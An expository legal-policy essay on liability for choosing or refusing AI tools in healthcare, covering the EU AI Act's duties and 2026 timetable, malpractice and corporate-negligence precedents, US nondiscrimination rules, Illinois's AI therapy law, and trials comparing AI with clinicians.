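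A provider breaks this ban by selling a system for this purpose. It also breaks the ban by selling a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. This second test resembles negligence, because the regulator examines what could go wrong and what the provider did to prevent it. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

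Suppose an advertising agency uses an image generator with poor safeguards, and the generator unexpectedly produces a nude picture of a real model. The agency has not broken the ban, even if it was careless to choose that generator, because the amending regulation expressly excludes accidental output. The person pictured may still have a claim under national law, which the regulation leaves intact. The agency's choice of tool would matter in that claim.

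### What a high-risk label leaves open

The Act allows high-risk uses subject to conditions. The provider must test its tool, declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions and judge the remaining risks acceptable. A tool can meet these requirements and still be worse than the people it replaces. The triage tool misses more patients than the nurses do, but the Act doesn't require the hospital to know how many the nurses miss.

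The hospital that fails the Hand formula because the tool saves it only $30 per patient can still comply fully with Article 26 by training its overseers, keeping its logs and telling its patients. A hospital that saves $150 per patient has made a reasonable choice, but a regulator can fine it for deleting the logs after a month. Enforcing these duties would then penalise the hospital with the better reasons for using AI.

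Lawmakers considered benefits when they designed the categories. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider several criteria before it adds a use to Annex III, including how likely the use is to benefit people and by how much. But the Commission assesses a kind of use across Europe, and the answer may be different for a particular hospital with unusually good nurses.

This arrangement has practical advantages. An inspector can easily check whether a hospital has kept its logs, while estimating how many illnesses its nurses would have caught takes months of data and an expert. Compliance also produces evidence for a later negligence case. If the tool's instructions give a miss rate of 1.2%, the hospital can hardly claim that it could not have known the risk. Under Article 26, the duties to follow instructions and assign oversight don't displace a deployer's other duties under national law,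 so a patient can still sue a hospital that obeyed them over its decision to use the tool.

### The timetable since July 2026

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them and set the following timetable.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
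| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on intimate imagery and child abuse material; the duty to mark synthetic content, for systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems built into products under Annex I |
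| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The official reason for the delay was that companies had no finished technical standards to follow. A provider that meets an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested standards in 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had completed one, on quality management. More than 110 European businesses had also lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

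The Commission had proposed starting the duties only after it confirmed that standards were ready. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead so that companies can plan, but the duties may start before the standards are ready.

Legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem. She is largely right that little changed for deployers, since triage is still high-risk and the main duties in Article 26 are the same. Whether those duties are excessive depends on the deployer's scale. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. Even if the hospital bore the higher figure alone in one year,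 it would pay about €4 for each of its 10,000 patients, while a clinic with 200 patients would pay about €200 for each.

The delay also has a downside for patients, because hospitals can use triage tools for another 16 months without these duties, and some can do so for longer. If a provider sells at least one unit of a tool before December 2027, the high-risk rules don't apply to that type and model until its design changes significantly. A private hospital could buy the unchanged tool in 2029 and still have no duties under Article 26. This gives providers a reason to sell early and then leave the design unchanged. A provider might hold back an update that would cut the miss rate to 0.8% if it were a large enough change to trigger the full rules.

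### From a breach to damages

The Act gives injured people no right to compensation. They can complain to the market surveillance authority, but any fine goes to the state. A patient who wants compensation has to claim it under national law and show that the hospital's breach of the Act caused her injury.

Lawyers in Ireland and other common-law countries call such a claim breach of statutory duty. In German law, section 823(2) of the Civil Code makes a person liable for culpably breaking a statute that protects others. A court would have to decide for each duty whether lawmakers meant it to protect individuals against this kind of harm. The duty to use suitable input data plausibly protects patients, but the duty to inform workers' representatives does not protect patients from a missed illness. Belgian law makes such claims easier, because breaking a specific legal rule generally counts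 as fault in itself.

In each system, the breach mainly helps the patient prove fault. She still has to prove causation, which can be hard. The hospital's changed intake form, for example, raised the tool's misses from 120 patients a year to 200. If the new form only added misses, it caused 80 of the 200. If a patient can't show that she was one of the 80, there is only a 40% chance that the breach harmed her, so she loses wherever courts require a probability above 50%. Few patients can bring such a claim yet, because Article 26 doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, they have to rely on ordinary negligence.

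In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make claims of this kind easier. Courts could have ordered a provider or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and if it refused, they could have presumed that it had broken the relevant duty. The directive also contained a presumption of causation. The patient would have had to show three things:

- The hospital was at fault because it broke a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage.
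- It was reasonably likely that this fault had influenced the tool's output.
- The output had led to her injury.

The court would then have presumed that the fault caused the output, unless the hospital proved otherwise. The faults the proposal mentioned for deployers of high-risk systems were ignoring the instructions, failing to suspend use when necessary, and feeding the system irrelevant data.

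A patient injured after the form change might have won under this rule. A 40% chance could count as "reasonably likely", and the hospital would then have had to disprove the link. The hospital would probably have offered the same statistics, and the proposal didn't settle whether a 60% chance that the form was harmless would rebut the presumption. The patient would still have had to show that prompt treatment would have prevented her injury.

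The proposed directive would have helped a patient less if her hospital's only fault was carelessness in choosing the tool. That choice breaks no duty in Article 26, so she would have had to identify a duty it did break elsewhere in EU or national law. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

The withdrawal of the proposal made no difference to some triage patients. The proposal's preamble excluded cases in which AI only advised a person who then made the decision, on the theory that a court can trace the injury back to the decision-maker in the usual way. A patient whom a nurse sent to the waiting room on the tool's advice would have had to prove causation without the presumption even if the proposal had become law.

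## How does medicine judge the decision to use AI?

A patient whom a nurse sent to the waiting room on a tool's advice would usually sue for medical malpractice, which is negligence law applied to health professionals. Courts judge a doctor or nurse by the medical standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a competent professional in the same circumstances. This standard is choice-based, so if a surgeon operates competently and the patient dies, the family has no claim. The plaintiff's lawyers normally need another doctor to testify that the treatment fell short. The exceptions are injuries that almost never happen without carelessness, such as a sponge left in the abdomen, from which jurors may infer fault. A missed illness is not an exception, because competent nurses also miss illnesses.

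### From custom to reasonable care

In most of negligence law, common practice is only evidence of what is reasonable, but American courts long let the medical profession set its own standard. They looked to methods "generally recognized and accepted by the branch of the profession" to which the doctor belonged (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, 2025). A doctor who did what colleagues did was safe from liability, even if their shared practice lagged behind the evidence.

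Some judges have found doctors negligent even when they followed standard practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (Washington, 1974), a 32-year-old woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma because her eye doctors had not measured the pressure in her eyes. The profession did not routinely test people under 40, since only about one in 25,000 of them has the disease. The state's Supreme Court held the doctors negligent anyway, because the test was inexpensive and harmless.

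In 2024 members of the American Law Institute approved the first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. Its section 5 defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. UNLV's teaching page *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* describes custom as informing this standard but not determining it. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson, King and colleagues, 2025) explains that juries can in some cases override a customary practice that falls short of contemporary standards. Courts are not required to follow restatements, so custom may still decide cases in some states.

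The change could matter for AI if, for example, every clinic in a state relied on diagnostic software without testing it on its own patients. Under a strict custom rule, a doctor could defend herself by showing that everyone did the same, but section 5 would allow a jury to find the common practice careless.

English law moved in a similar direction. In 1954 John Bolam fractured his hips during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave without a muscle relaxant or restraints. Doctors disagreed about whether to use either. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors oppose it. The hospital won. Forty years later, in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, the House of Lords added that the supporting experts must have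 weighed the risks and benefits and reached a logical conclusion.

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, advises that these two judgments still govern claims involving AI and that no case law has yet clarified how they apply. A doctor who accepted an unusual recommendation from AI software would need to find responsible colleagues who would have accepted it too. Under *Bolitho*, it would hardly be enough for those colleagues to say that the software recommended it. Trial results showing that patients fared well when doctors followed the software would be a stronger justification.

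### Following or rejecting the software

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how the standard of care applies to a doctor who receives AI advice. They varied whether the software recommends standard care, whether the recommendation is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it. They assumed that the right treatment leaves the patient unharmed and the wrong one injures her.

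| The AI's recommendation | If the doctor follows it | If the doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, right for the patient | No injury, no liability | Injury and liability |
| Standard care, wrong for the patient | Injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |
| Non-standard care, right for the patient | No injury, no liability | Injury, no liability |
| Non-standard care, wrong for the patient | Injury and liability | No injury, no liability |

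The doctor is liable in only two of the eight cases. In both, the doctor departed from standard care and the patient was worse off as a result.

Doctors therefore take a legal risk when they follow an unorthodox recommendation, even from very good software. Suppose the software recommends a non-standard treatment for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A doctor who always follows it injures ten patients and is liable to all of them, while a doctor who always refuses injures 90 and is liable to none. Price and colleagues concluded that doctors are legally safest using AI to confirm their decisions, which gives up much of the benefit it could bring.

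Because of the harm trigger, a doctor who accepts a strange recommendation without thinking about it pays only if the software was wrong.

The table leaves out that a doctor can do more with a recommendation than obey or ignore it. If software marks a shadow on a scan, there may be no custom of following the software, but a competent doctor would probably look again. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns that a clinician who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. According to the review, a clinician who doesn't use AI at all is not yet negligent. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who overrule AI are more likely to lose in court.

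The choice of tool has drawn less attention than the choice to follow it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, another review, notes that adopting an inadequately validated tool too early could be negligent, and that institutions should not leave the whole burden to individual clinicians. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, addressed hospitals more directly. They studied American lawsuits over software that had injured people, and suggested that a hospital estimate the liability risk of each tool from four things:

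- how likely the tool is to make errors, and of what kind
- how likely staff are to catch an error in time
- how serious the harm would be if they didn't
- how likely an injured patient is to win compensation

To estimate its legal costs, a hospital needs to know how many patients could prove that switching to an AI triage tool harmed them, but that number can distort the decision to deploy. If the tool misses mostly the same patients as the nurses did, injured patients will usually be unable to prove that the switch harmed them. A risk manager could then correctly report that the tool carries little liability, even if it makes triage less safe.

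### The hospital's own negligence

Many American surgeons are not employees of the hospitals where they operate, so the hospitals often aren't vicariously liable for the surgeons' negligence. Courts responded with the doctrine of corporate negligence, which makes a hospital liable for its own failures in running the institution.

The leading case is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1965. Dorrence Darling, aged 18, broke his leg in a college football game, and the doctor on call put it in a plaster cast. His toes swelled and turned dark, but nobody intervened effectively, and surgeons at another hospital eventually had to amputate his leg below the knee. The court upheld a verdict against the first hospital because the jury could find that it had too few nurses able to recognise the danger, or that it should have required another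 doctor to review the treatment. The jury could also consider accreditation standards, state licensing rules and the hospital's bylaws as evidence of what the hospital should have done.

Negligent credentialing is this claim applied to choosing doctors. Credentialing is the check a hospital makes before it gives a doctor privileges, meaning permission to perform particular procedures there. In *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1981), a surgeon damaged a nerve and an artery in James Johnson's thigh while trying to remove a pin fragment from his hip. The hospital had not investigated the surgeon's application, and other hospitals had already refused or restricted his privileges. The jury put 80% of the fault on the hospital and 20% on the surgeon. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a hospital must use reasonable care in choosing its medical staff and is responsible for knowing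 what a proper check would have revealed.

In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a hospital must use reasonable care to keep its facilities and equipment safe and adequate, choose and retain competent doctors, oversee everyone who practises medicine on its premises, and adopt and enforce adequate policies for patient care. A patient who sues must show that the hospital knew or should have known of the problem, and that its negligence was a substantial factor in the harm.

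### Is vetting a tool like vetting a surgeon?

A triage tool plausibly falls under three of the *Thompson* duties, because it is equipment, the hospital needs a policy for using it, and it does work that would otherwise require a professional's judgement. For a bed or an infusion pump, a hospital can usually rely on a reputable maker and then maintain the equipment. Software that determines which patients see a doctor first needs more scrutiny, closer to credentialing, in which the hospital checks how well a candidate has actually performed.

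Hospitals can easily apply some of their practices for credentialing surgeons to AI tools. Just as a hospital may allow a surgeon to do hip operations but not heart surgery, it can approve a tool for adults but not for children. Hospitals often have an experienced colleague watch a new surgeon's first operations, and they could similarly run software silently alongside nurses before relying on it.

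A hospital can look up a doctor's record more easily than an AI system's. American hospitals must check the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal file of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions, when a doctor applies for privileges and every two years after that. If a hospital doesn't check, the law presumes that it knows what the file contains. Hospitals have no comparable file for AI systems. The Food and Drug Administration oversees software that counts as a medical device, but not all the AI in health care (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

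Developers' own figures are not always a good substitute for a hospital's own testing. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The program missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, whereas its developer had reported at least 0.76. A hospital would have known this if it had run the same test before relying on the program. In 2024 Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patient records, settled with the Texas attorney general over its advertised error rate of less than one in 100,000, but denied wrongdoing.

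American hospitals may also get less information from AI providers. Federal certification rules have required developers of health record software to supply a "model card" describing how an AI tool works and how the developer tested it. In December 2025 the federal office for health technology proposed dropping this requirement, and Fenwick, a law firm, expected the final rule in August 2026. Without model cards, a hospital would have a stronger excuse for not knowing a tool's limits, unless courts expect it to demand the information in its contract or test the tool itself.

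### The nurse and the hospital

Malpractice law gives triage nurses a reason to use the tool differently than the hospital's managers planned. Suppose the hospital has a written triage protocol that counts as standard care. If the tool ranks a patient lower than the protocol does and the nurse accepts this, she risks liability if the patient turns out to be ill. If the tool ranks a patient higher, she can accept with almost no legal risk, because seeing a doctor early seldom hurts anyone. So a cautious nurse will assess everyone herself and follow the tool only when it ranks a patient higher than the protocol does.

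If the nurses and the tool make independent errors, then on the earlier figures only 12 patients a year would be missed by both. A desk that treats a patient as urgent if either marks them so would miss only those 12, compared with 100 for the nurses alone. It would also mark about 2,820 patients as urgent, nearly twice the nurses' 1,500.

This may be a good arrangement. It avoids 88 misses worth $4.4 million, so it pays for itself if each of the 1,320 extra urgent patients costs the hospital less than about $3,300 and the longer queue doesn't harm others. But the tool no longer saves nursing time, because nurses still assess every patient, so a hospital that justified buying it by the $150 of nursing time saved per patient would need another justification. NHS Resolution tells clinicians always to check an AI result before acting on it, which is sensible for safety but removes much of the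 saving.

The managers could instead order nurses to accept the tool's rankings. A nurse who followed the order could still be liable if she ignored obvious danger signs, but otherwise the patient's best claim would be against the hospital for adopting the policy. Bettelheim reports that under its November 2026 policy, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants the law to hold hospitals and insurers responsible for harmful errors when they require staff to use a particular AI product.

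The AMA's proposal makes a hospital responsible because it decided to impose the tool, but the hospital is then liable for harmful errors however carefully it chose. The proposal also deserves some caution because the AMA represents doctors, who would pay less under it. Hospitals generally want to put more of the responsibility on developers. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the AMA's underlying argument that many aspects of AI deployment are outside a doctor's control. That is true of a compulsory triage tool, but much less true of a chatbot that a doctor decides to consult.

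### The duty to look for discrimination

Section 92.210 of *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*, a regulation of the US Department of Health and Human Services, applies to hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding. These organisations may not discriminate through a tool that supports decisions about patient care, whether or not it uses AI. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk took effect in May 2025, and a hospital can breach them before any patient is hurt.

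*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health organisations, explains how the office would judge reasonable efforts. It would consider the hospital's size and resources, what information was available when the hospital used the tool, whether the hospital used it as the developer intended, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. These factors concern the hospital's decision. The letter suggests that purchasing staff ask vendors which inputs a tool uses and prefer vendors who answer.

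One example in the letter is a formula for estimating kidney function that gave different results for Black patients, which led doctors to refer fewer of them to specialists. A hospital could reduce the risk by switching to a newer formula that ignores race. When the regulator considers that switch, it compares the tool with an available alternative, a comparison the EU AI Act rarely requires for a high-risk system.

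The triage tool's higher miss rate among patients who speak little English could count as discrimination by national origin. The tool almost certainly uses age, one of the listed characteristics, as an input, so the rule requires the hospital to try to reduce that risk, for instance by having nurses triage those patients instead. If the tool used none of the listed characteristics, the rule would not require the hospital to look for the problem, even though the gap between patients would be just as large. The rule also doesn't cover a tool that performs equally badly for everyone.

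The rule is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the same regulation that concerned gender identity. A Federal Register notice (2026) lists those parts, which do not include section 92.210, and confirms that the rest still applies. The rule's practical effect has been less certain since July 2026, when HHS ended liability for unintended unequal effects under Title VI, an older civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, notes that this change applies only to Title VI. But the statute behind section 92.210 bans racial discrimination by reference to Title VI, so a hospital may argue that unintended racial disparities no longer count under section 92.210 either.

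### Illinois and AI therapy

States have also restricted particular medical uses of AI. King & Spalding's *The Rural Health Transformation Program* surveys state laws and finds that many concern behavioural health, especially chatbots.

Illinois went furthest in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. A therapist may use AI for administration and for support such as keeping notes, but needs the patient's written consent if the software records or transcribes the session. The therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with patients, or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

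Like the bans in the EU AI Act, the Illinois ban judges the choice to use AI, whether or not it causes harm. A clinic can't defend itself by showing that its chatbot helps patients as much as its therapists do, or that the patients would otherwise have had no treatment. There is some evidence that a chatbot can be better than no treatment. In a 2025 trial, people who used Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, improved more than people on a waiting list. However, staff monitored the conversations, and the trial didn't compare the chatbot with a therapist, so it supports only the use of a supervised chatbot over no treatment. Illinois lawmakers had reason to worry about products without such supervision, but their ban also covers a careful clinic with a long waiting list.

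### Guidance on choosing a tool

Professional guidance mostly leaves the choice to the hospital and describes how to make it. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It advises hospitals to assess tools for risk and bias, monitor them after adoption and report safety problems confidentially. Although the guidance is voluntary, a plaintiff's lawyer will probably try to introduce it in court when a hospital has ignored it, because the *Darling* jury was allowed to consider accreditation standards.

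In England, NHS Resolution recommends that hospitals check whether a tool is a medical device, complete a data protection assessment and train staff on its limits. They should also record which version was in use at any time, since a hospital can hardly defend its choice without knowing which version the patient encountered. Their contracts should require the manufacturer to carry adequate insurance. NHS England has warned hospitals and family doctors that unapproved transcription software could put patients at risk, according to Fortune (2025). Practices that use approved software "may still be liable" for negligence claims, according to NHS England guidance reported by Pulse, a magazine for family doctors.

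The AMA adopted a policy in June 2026 to develop standards for validating clinical decision tools and explaining their advice. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's liability framework also targets indemnification clauses, which make one side of a contract cover the other's losses. If a hospital agrees to cover the vendor's losses, the vendor has less reason to fix errors, and the hospital has more reason to test the tool before signing.

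### What patients have sued over

Lawsuits so far have seldom challenged a hospital's decision to adopt AI. In 2023 an Alabama court ruled on the death of a patient whose care had included a heart screening program. According to Bettelheim, the developer was not held liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor* (Bonk, 2026) describes a July 2026 lawsuit over ChatGPT's advice about a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The pastor had consulted the chatbot himself, so no hospital had chosen it for him.

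Other suits concern how organisations introduced AI. MedCity News' *Artificial Intelligence Coverage* reported in November 2026 on several cases about recorded conversations between patients and doctors. In one, a patient alleges that Sharp HealthCare in San Diego used an AI note-taking tool to record his appointment without his consent. The patients object to the lack of consent and the sharing of their data, and their objections would apply even if the tools made no mistakes.

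A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth more directly concerns the decision to use AI. Families allege that the insurer relied on a program called nH Predict, instead of doctors, to decide when to stop paying for patients' care after they left the hospital. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed the contract claims to continue, because UnitedHealth had written in its policy documents that doctors and clinical staff would make such decisions. UnitedHealth denies that the program decides coverage. If the families are right, the insurer was wrong to use the program this way even if the program was accurate, because doing so broke its promise to customers.

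NHS Resolution in England has begun to receive claims in which AI may have played a part, according to an article by the ethicist Daniel Sokol cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Regulators have also received complaints about individual clinicians. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, received eight in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026, according to HSJ, a health service journal. Such complaints can't be made against the managers who bought the software unless those managers are doctors.

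Hospitals nevertheless expect to be the main defendants. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between hospitals and AI developers over who will be responsible for agents. He pointed to Doctronic as a company that has accepted some of the risk. It is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has taken out malpractice insurance. If one of its renewals injures a patient, a court will have to decide whether to compare that renewal with what a competent doctor would have prescribed or to examine the company's decision to let software renew prescriptions at all.

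## Can refusing to use AI be the wrong decision?

A choice-based standard also applies to a hospital's decision to keep AI out of its triage desk. Suppose nurses missed 1.0% of patients, and a new tool missed 0.5% but cost $40 more per patient. Switching would avoid $250 of expected harm per patient, so a hospital that kept its nurses would fail the Hand formula. The two classic precedents for such a claim involve a radio and an eye test.

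### Tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a safe anchorage at the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A gale rose the next morning, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey. The trial judge held the tugs unseaworthy because they carried no radio receivers, on which their masters could have heard storm warnings in time to take shelter.

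On appeal, Learned Hand, for whom the Hand formula is named, wrote the Second Circuit's opinion in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). He did not accept the trade's general failure to adopt radios as a defence. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable but never settles the matter, because a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

His statement is broader than the facts required. Petersen, in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case brief for law students, notes that four other tugs in the area had radios, heard the warnings and anchored safely. Some operators had therefore already decided that a radio was worth having, and the court could see how the radios had helped.

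The other tugs also made causation easier to prove, because a radio on the *Hooper* would have picked up the same forecasts. According to H2O's casebook page *The T.J. Hooper*, the cargo owners had evidence that the two masters would have turned back if they had heard the forecasts.

Judges have cited the case in hundreds of later decisions. In one opinion excerpted by vLex, the court read it narrowly, as allowing courts to override an industry's custom only when later technology has made that custom negligent. Even on this reading, a firm can't rely indefinitely on following industry custom.

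### An eye test for younger patients

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington quoted Hand's passage and applied it to doctors. Barbara Helling had been seeing her eye doctors since 1959, mostly about contact lenses. They followed their profession's custom of not testing patients under 40 for glaucoma, and first measured the pressure in her eyes in 1968. One of them testified that she had probably had glaucoma for ten years or more. The jury found for the doctors, but the Supreme Court overturned the verdict and held them negligent as a matter of law, leaving only the amount of damages to decide.

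The court reasoned that the one younger patient in 25,000 with the disease deserved the same protection as patients over 40. It did not weigh the cost of the test against its benefit. Doctors would have to test about 25,000 younger patients to find one case, which would cost $100,000 at $4 a test. If 2% of the tests gave a false alarm and each follow-up cost $200, the total would double to $200,000. Saving someone's sight may well be worth that much, but the court's argument, taken literally, would require a test for almost any rare disease.

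Three of the nine judges agreed with the result but not with the reasoning. Justice Utter thought it illogical to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He would have held them liable without fault, because the test was definitive, early treatment worked and the damage was irreversible.

*Helling* has had less influence than *The T.J. Hooper*. In 1975 Washington's legislature passed a statute that tied the standard of care back to the standard of the profession. The state's Supreme Court held in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) that the *Helling* rule survived the statute, but few other states adopted the rule. A transport firm that refuses a proven safety device is therefore easier to sue than a doctor who does the same, at least where medical custom still carries extra weight.

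### From better on average to a duty

The argument that professionals must use AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system makes fewer errors on average than the people who would otherwise do the task.
2. A reasonable person uses the method that makes fewer errors.
3. Someone who doesn't use the AI system is therefore negligent.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, accepted a qualified version of the view that refusing to use AI can be wrong. Its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, was drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the statement gives the example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is effective at finding tumours. A patient could criticise that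 decision, especially if it did not withstand logical analysis, as *Bolitho* requires.

According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the test for negligence is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism should have used AI in that context. Courts would decide this using professional guidance and expert evidence. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the statement is not binding but expects it to influence judges.

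Amelie Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues in Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* that a device's better average accuracy is not enough to create a duty to use it in English tort law. To decide whether using the device is reasonable, a doctor has to know how often it will be wrong for their own patients, who may differ from the people in the test data. The doctor also has to know whether it will make more mistakes than they would, since they may be better or worse than average.

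Her second point is a serious problem for the first premise. Suppose nurses nationally miss 1.0% of patients, a tool misses 0.8%, and the nurses at one hospital miss only 0.6%. If that hospital switched because the tool beat the national average, it would miss 20 more patients a year, so the hospital is right to refuse the tool.

Berz concludes that a duty to use a device usually requires information about its training data, design and limits. A duty to follow a particular result would also require some explanation of how the device reached it. Where these are missing, she would look to guidance from a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the health service in England. Such a body, unlike an individual doctor, has the resources to assess a device properly. In a later article, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically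 superior AI*, Berz adds that good overall figures can conceal systematic harm to minority groups.

Her objections work better for an individual doctor than for a hospital. A hospital that has run a silent trial of a tool can't easily claim that the comparison was too difficult. It can also limit its refusal to the groups the tool serves badly.

Her requirement of explanations is also questionable. Doctors prescribe drugs based on trials even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work. Berz replies that an AI device differs from a drug because the doctor must compare its judgement with their own. But a trial in which doctors work with the device makes that comparison for them, at least for doctors like those in the trial. Official endorsement would make a duty easier to prove, but the judges in *The T.J. Hooper* and *Helling* found a duty without it. Her view fits negligence law in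 general less well than it fits English medical law, where *Bolam* gives great weight to professional opinion.

The second premise also needs qualifying, because a reasonable person considers a method's cost as well as its error rate. If the new triage tool cost $300 more per patient, the hospital could reasonably refuse it, because the extra cost would exceed the $250 of harm it prevented.

### A screening trial and a set of simulated cases

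The best evidence for a duty to use AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

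The AI-supported radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The burden of a precaution in the Hand formula is usually a cost, but this precaution saves labour, so refusing it is hard to justify unless the software and its installation cost more than the labour saved.

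The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after the screening missed them. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. This difference could easily be chance. The researchers designed the trial to check that AI was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and AI met that standard. That result is good evidence that a clinic may reasonably use AI. A woman suing a clinic for *not* using it would rely more on the higher detection rate. Higher detection can sometimes mean finding harmless tumours, but the gain here was in invasive cancers, not in the earliest kind, which has yet to spread into surrounding tissue.

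Gommers and colleagues say that health services may consider adopting AI-supported screening, not that they must. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0, so the trial does not establish that a rival product or a later version works as well. The trial is also weaker evidence for clinics where one radiologist reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States.

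Microsoft found a much larger gap between AI and doctors. Its study, published in *Science* in October 2026, tested a system called MAI-DxO on simulated cases in which it could ask for information and order tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

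These figures are strong evidence that the system is good at diagnosis, but they support a legal duty less well than the smaller Swedish gap does. A patient has to show that a reasonable hospital would have used AI and that its patients would have been better off. The Swedish trial compared radiologists using the software in routine screening with the usual arrangement, on the same kind of patients, so its result includes any cases in which a radiologist wrongly ignored the software or trusted it too much. Microsoft compared its system working alone with doctors working alone, who could not refer baffling cases to specialists as they normally would. It measured correct diagnoses, not how many injuries a hospital would avoid by adopting the system or how many patients would have unnecessary tests.

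An earlier *Science* study, from April 2026, came closer to clinical practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that researchers in Boston gave an OpenAI model real emergency cases and graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the study could not measure whether the model's advice would have changed their care. Microsoft plans to test its system on patients at the same hospital, which could answer some of these questions.

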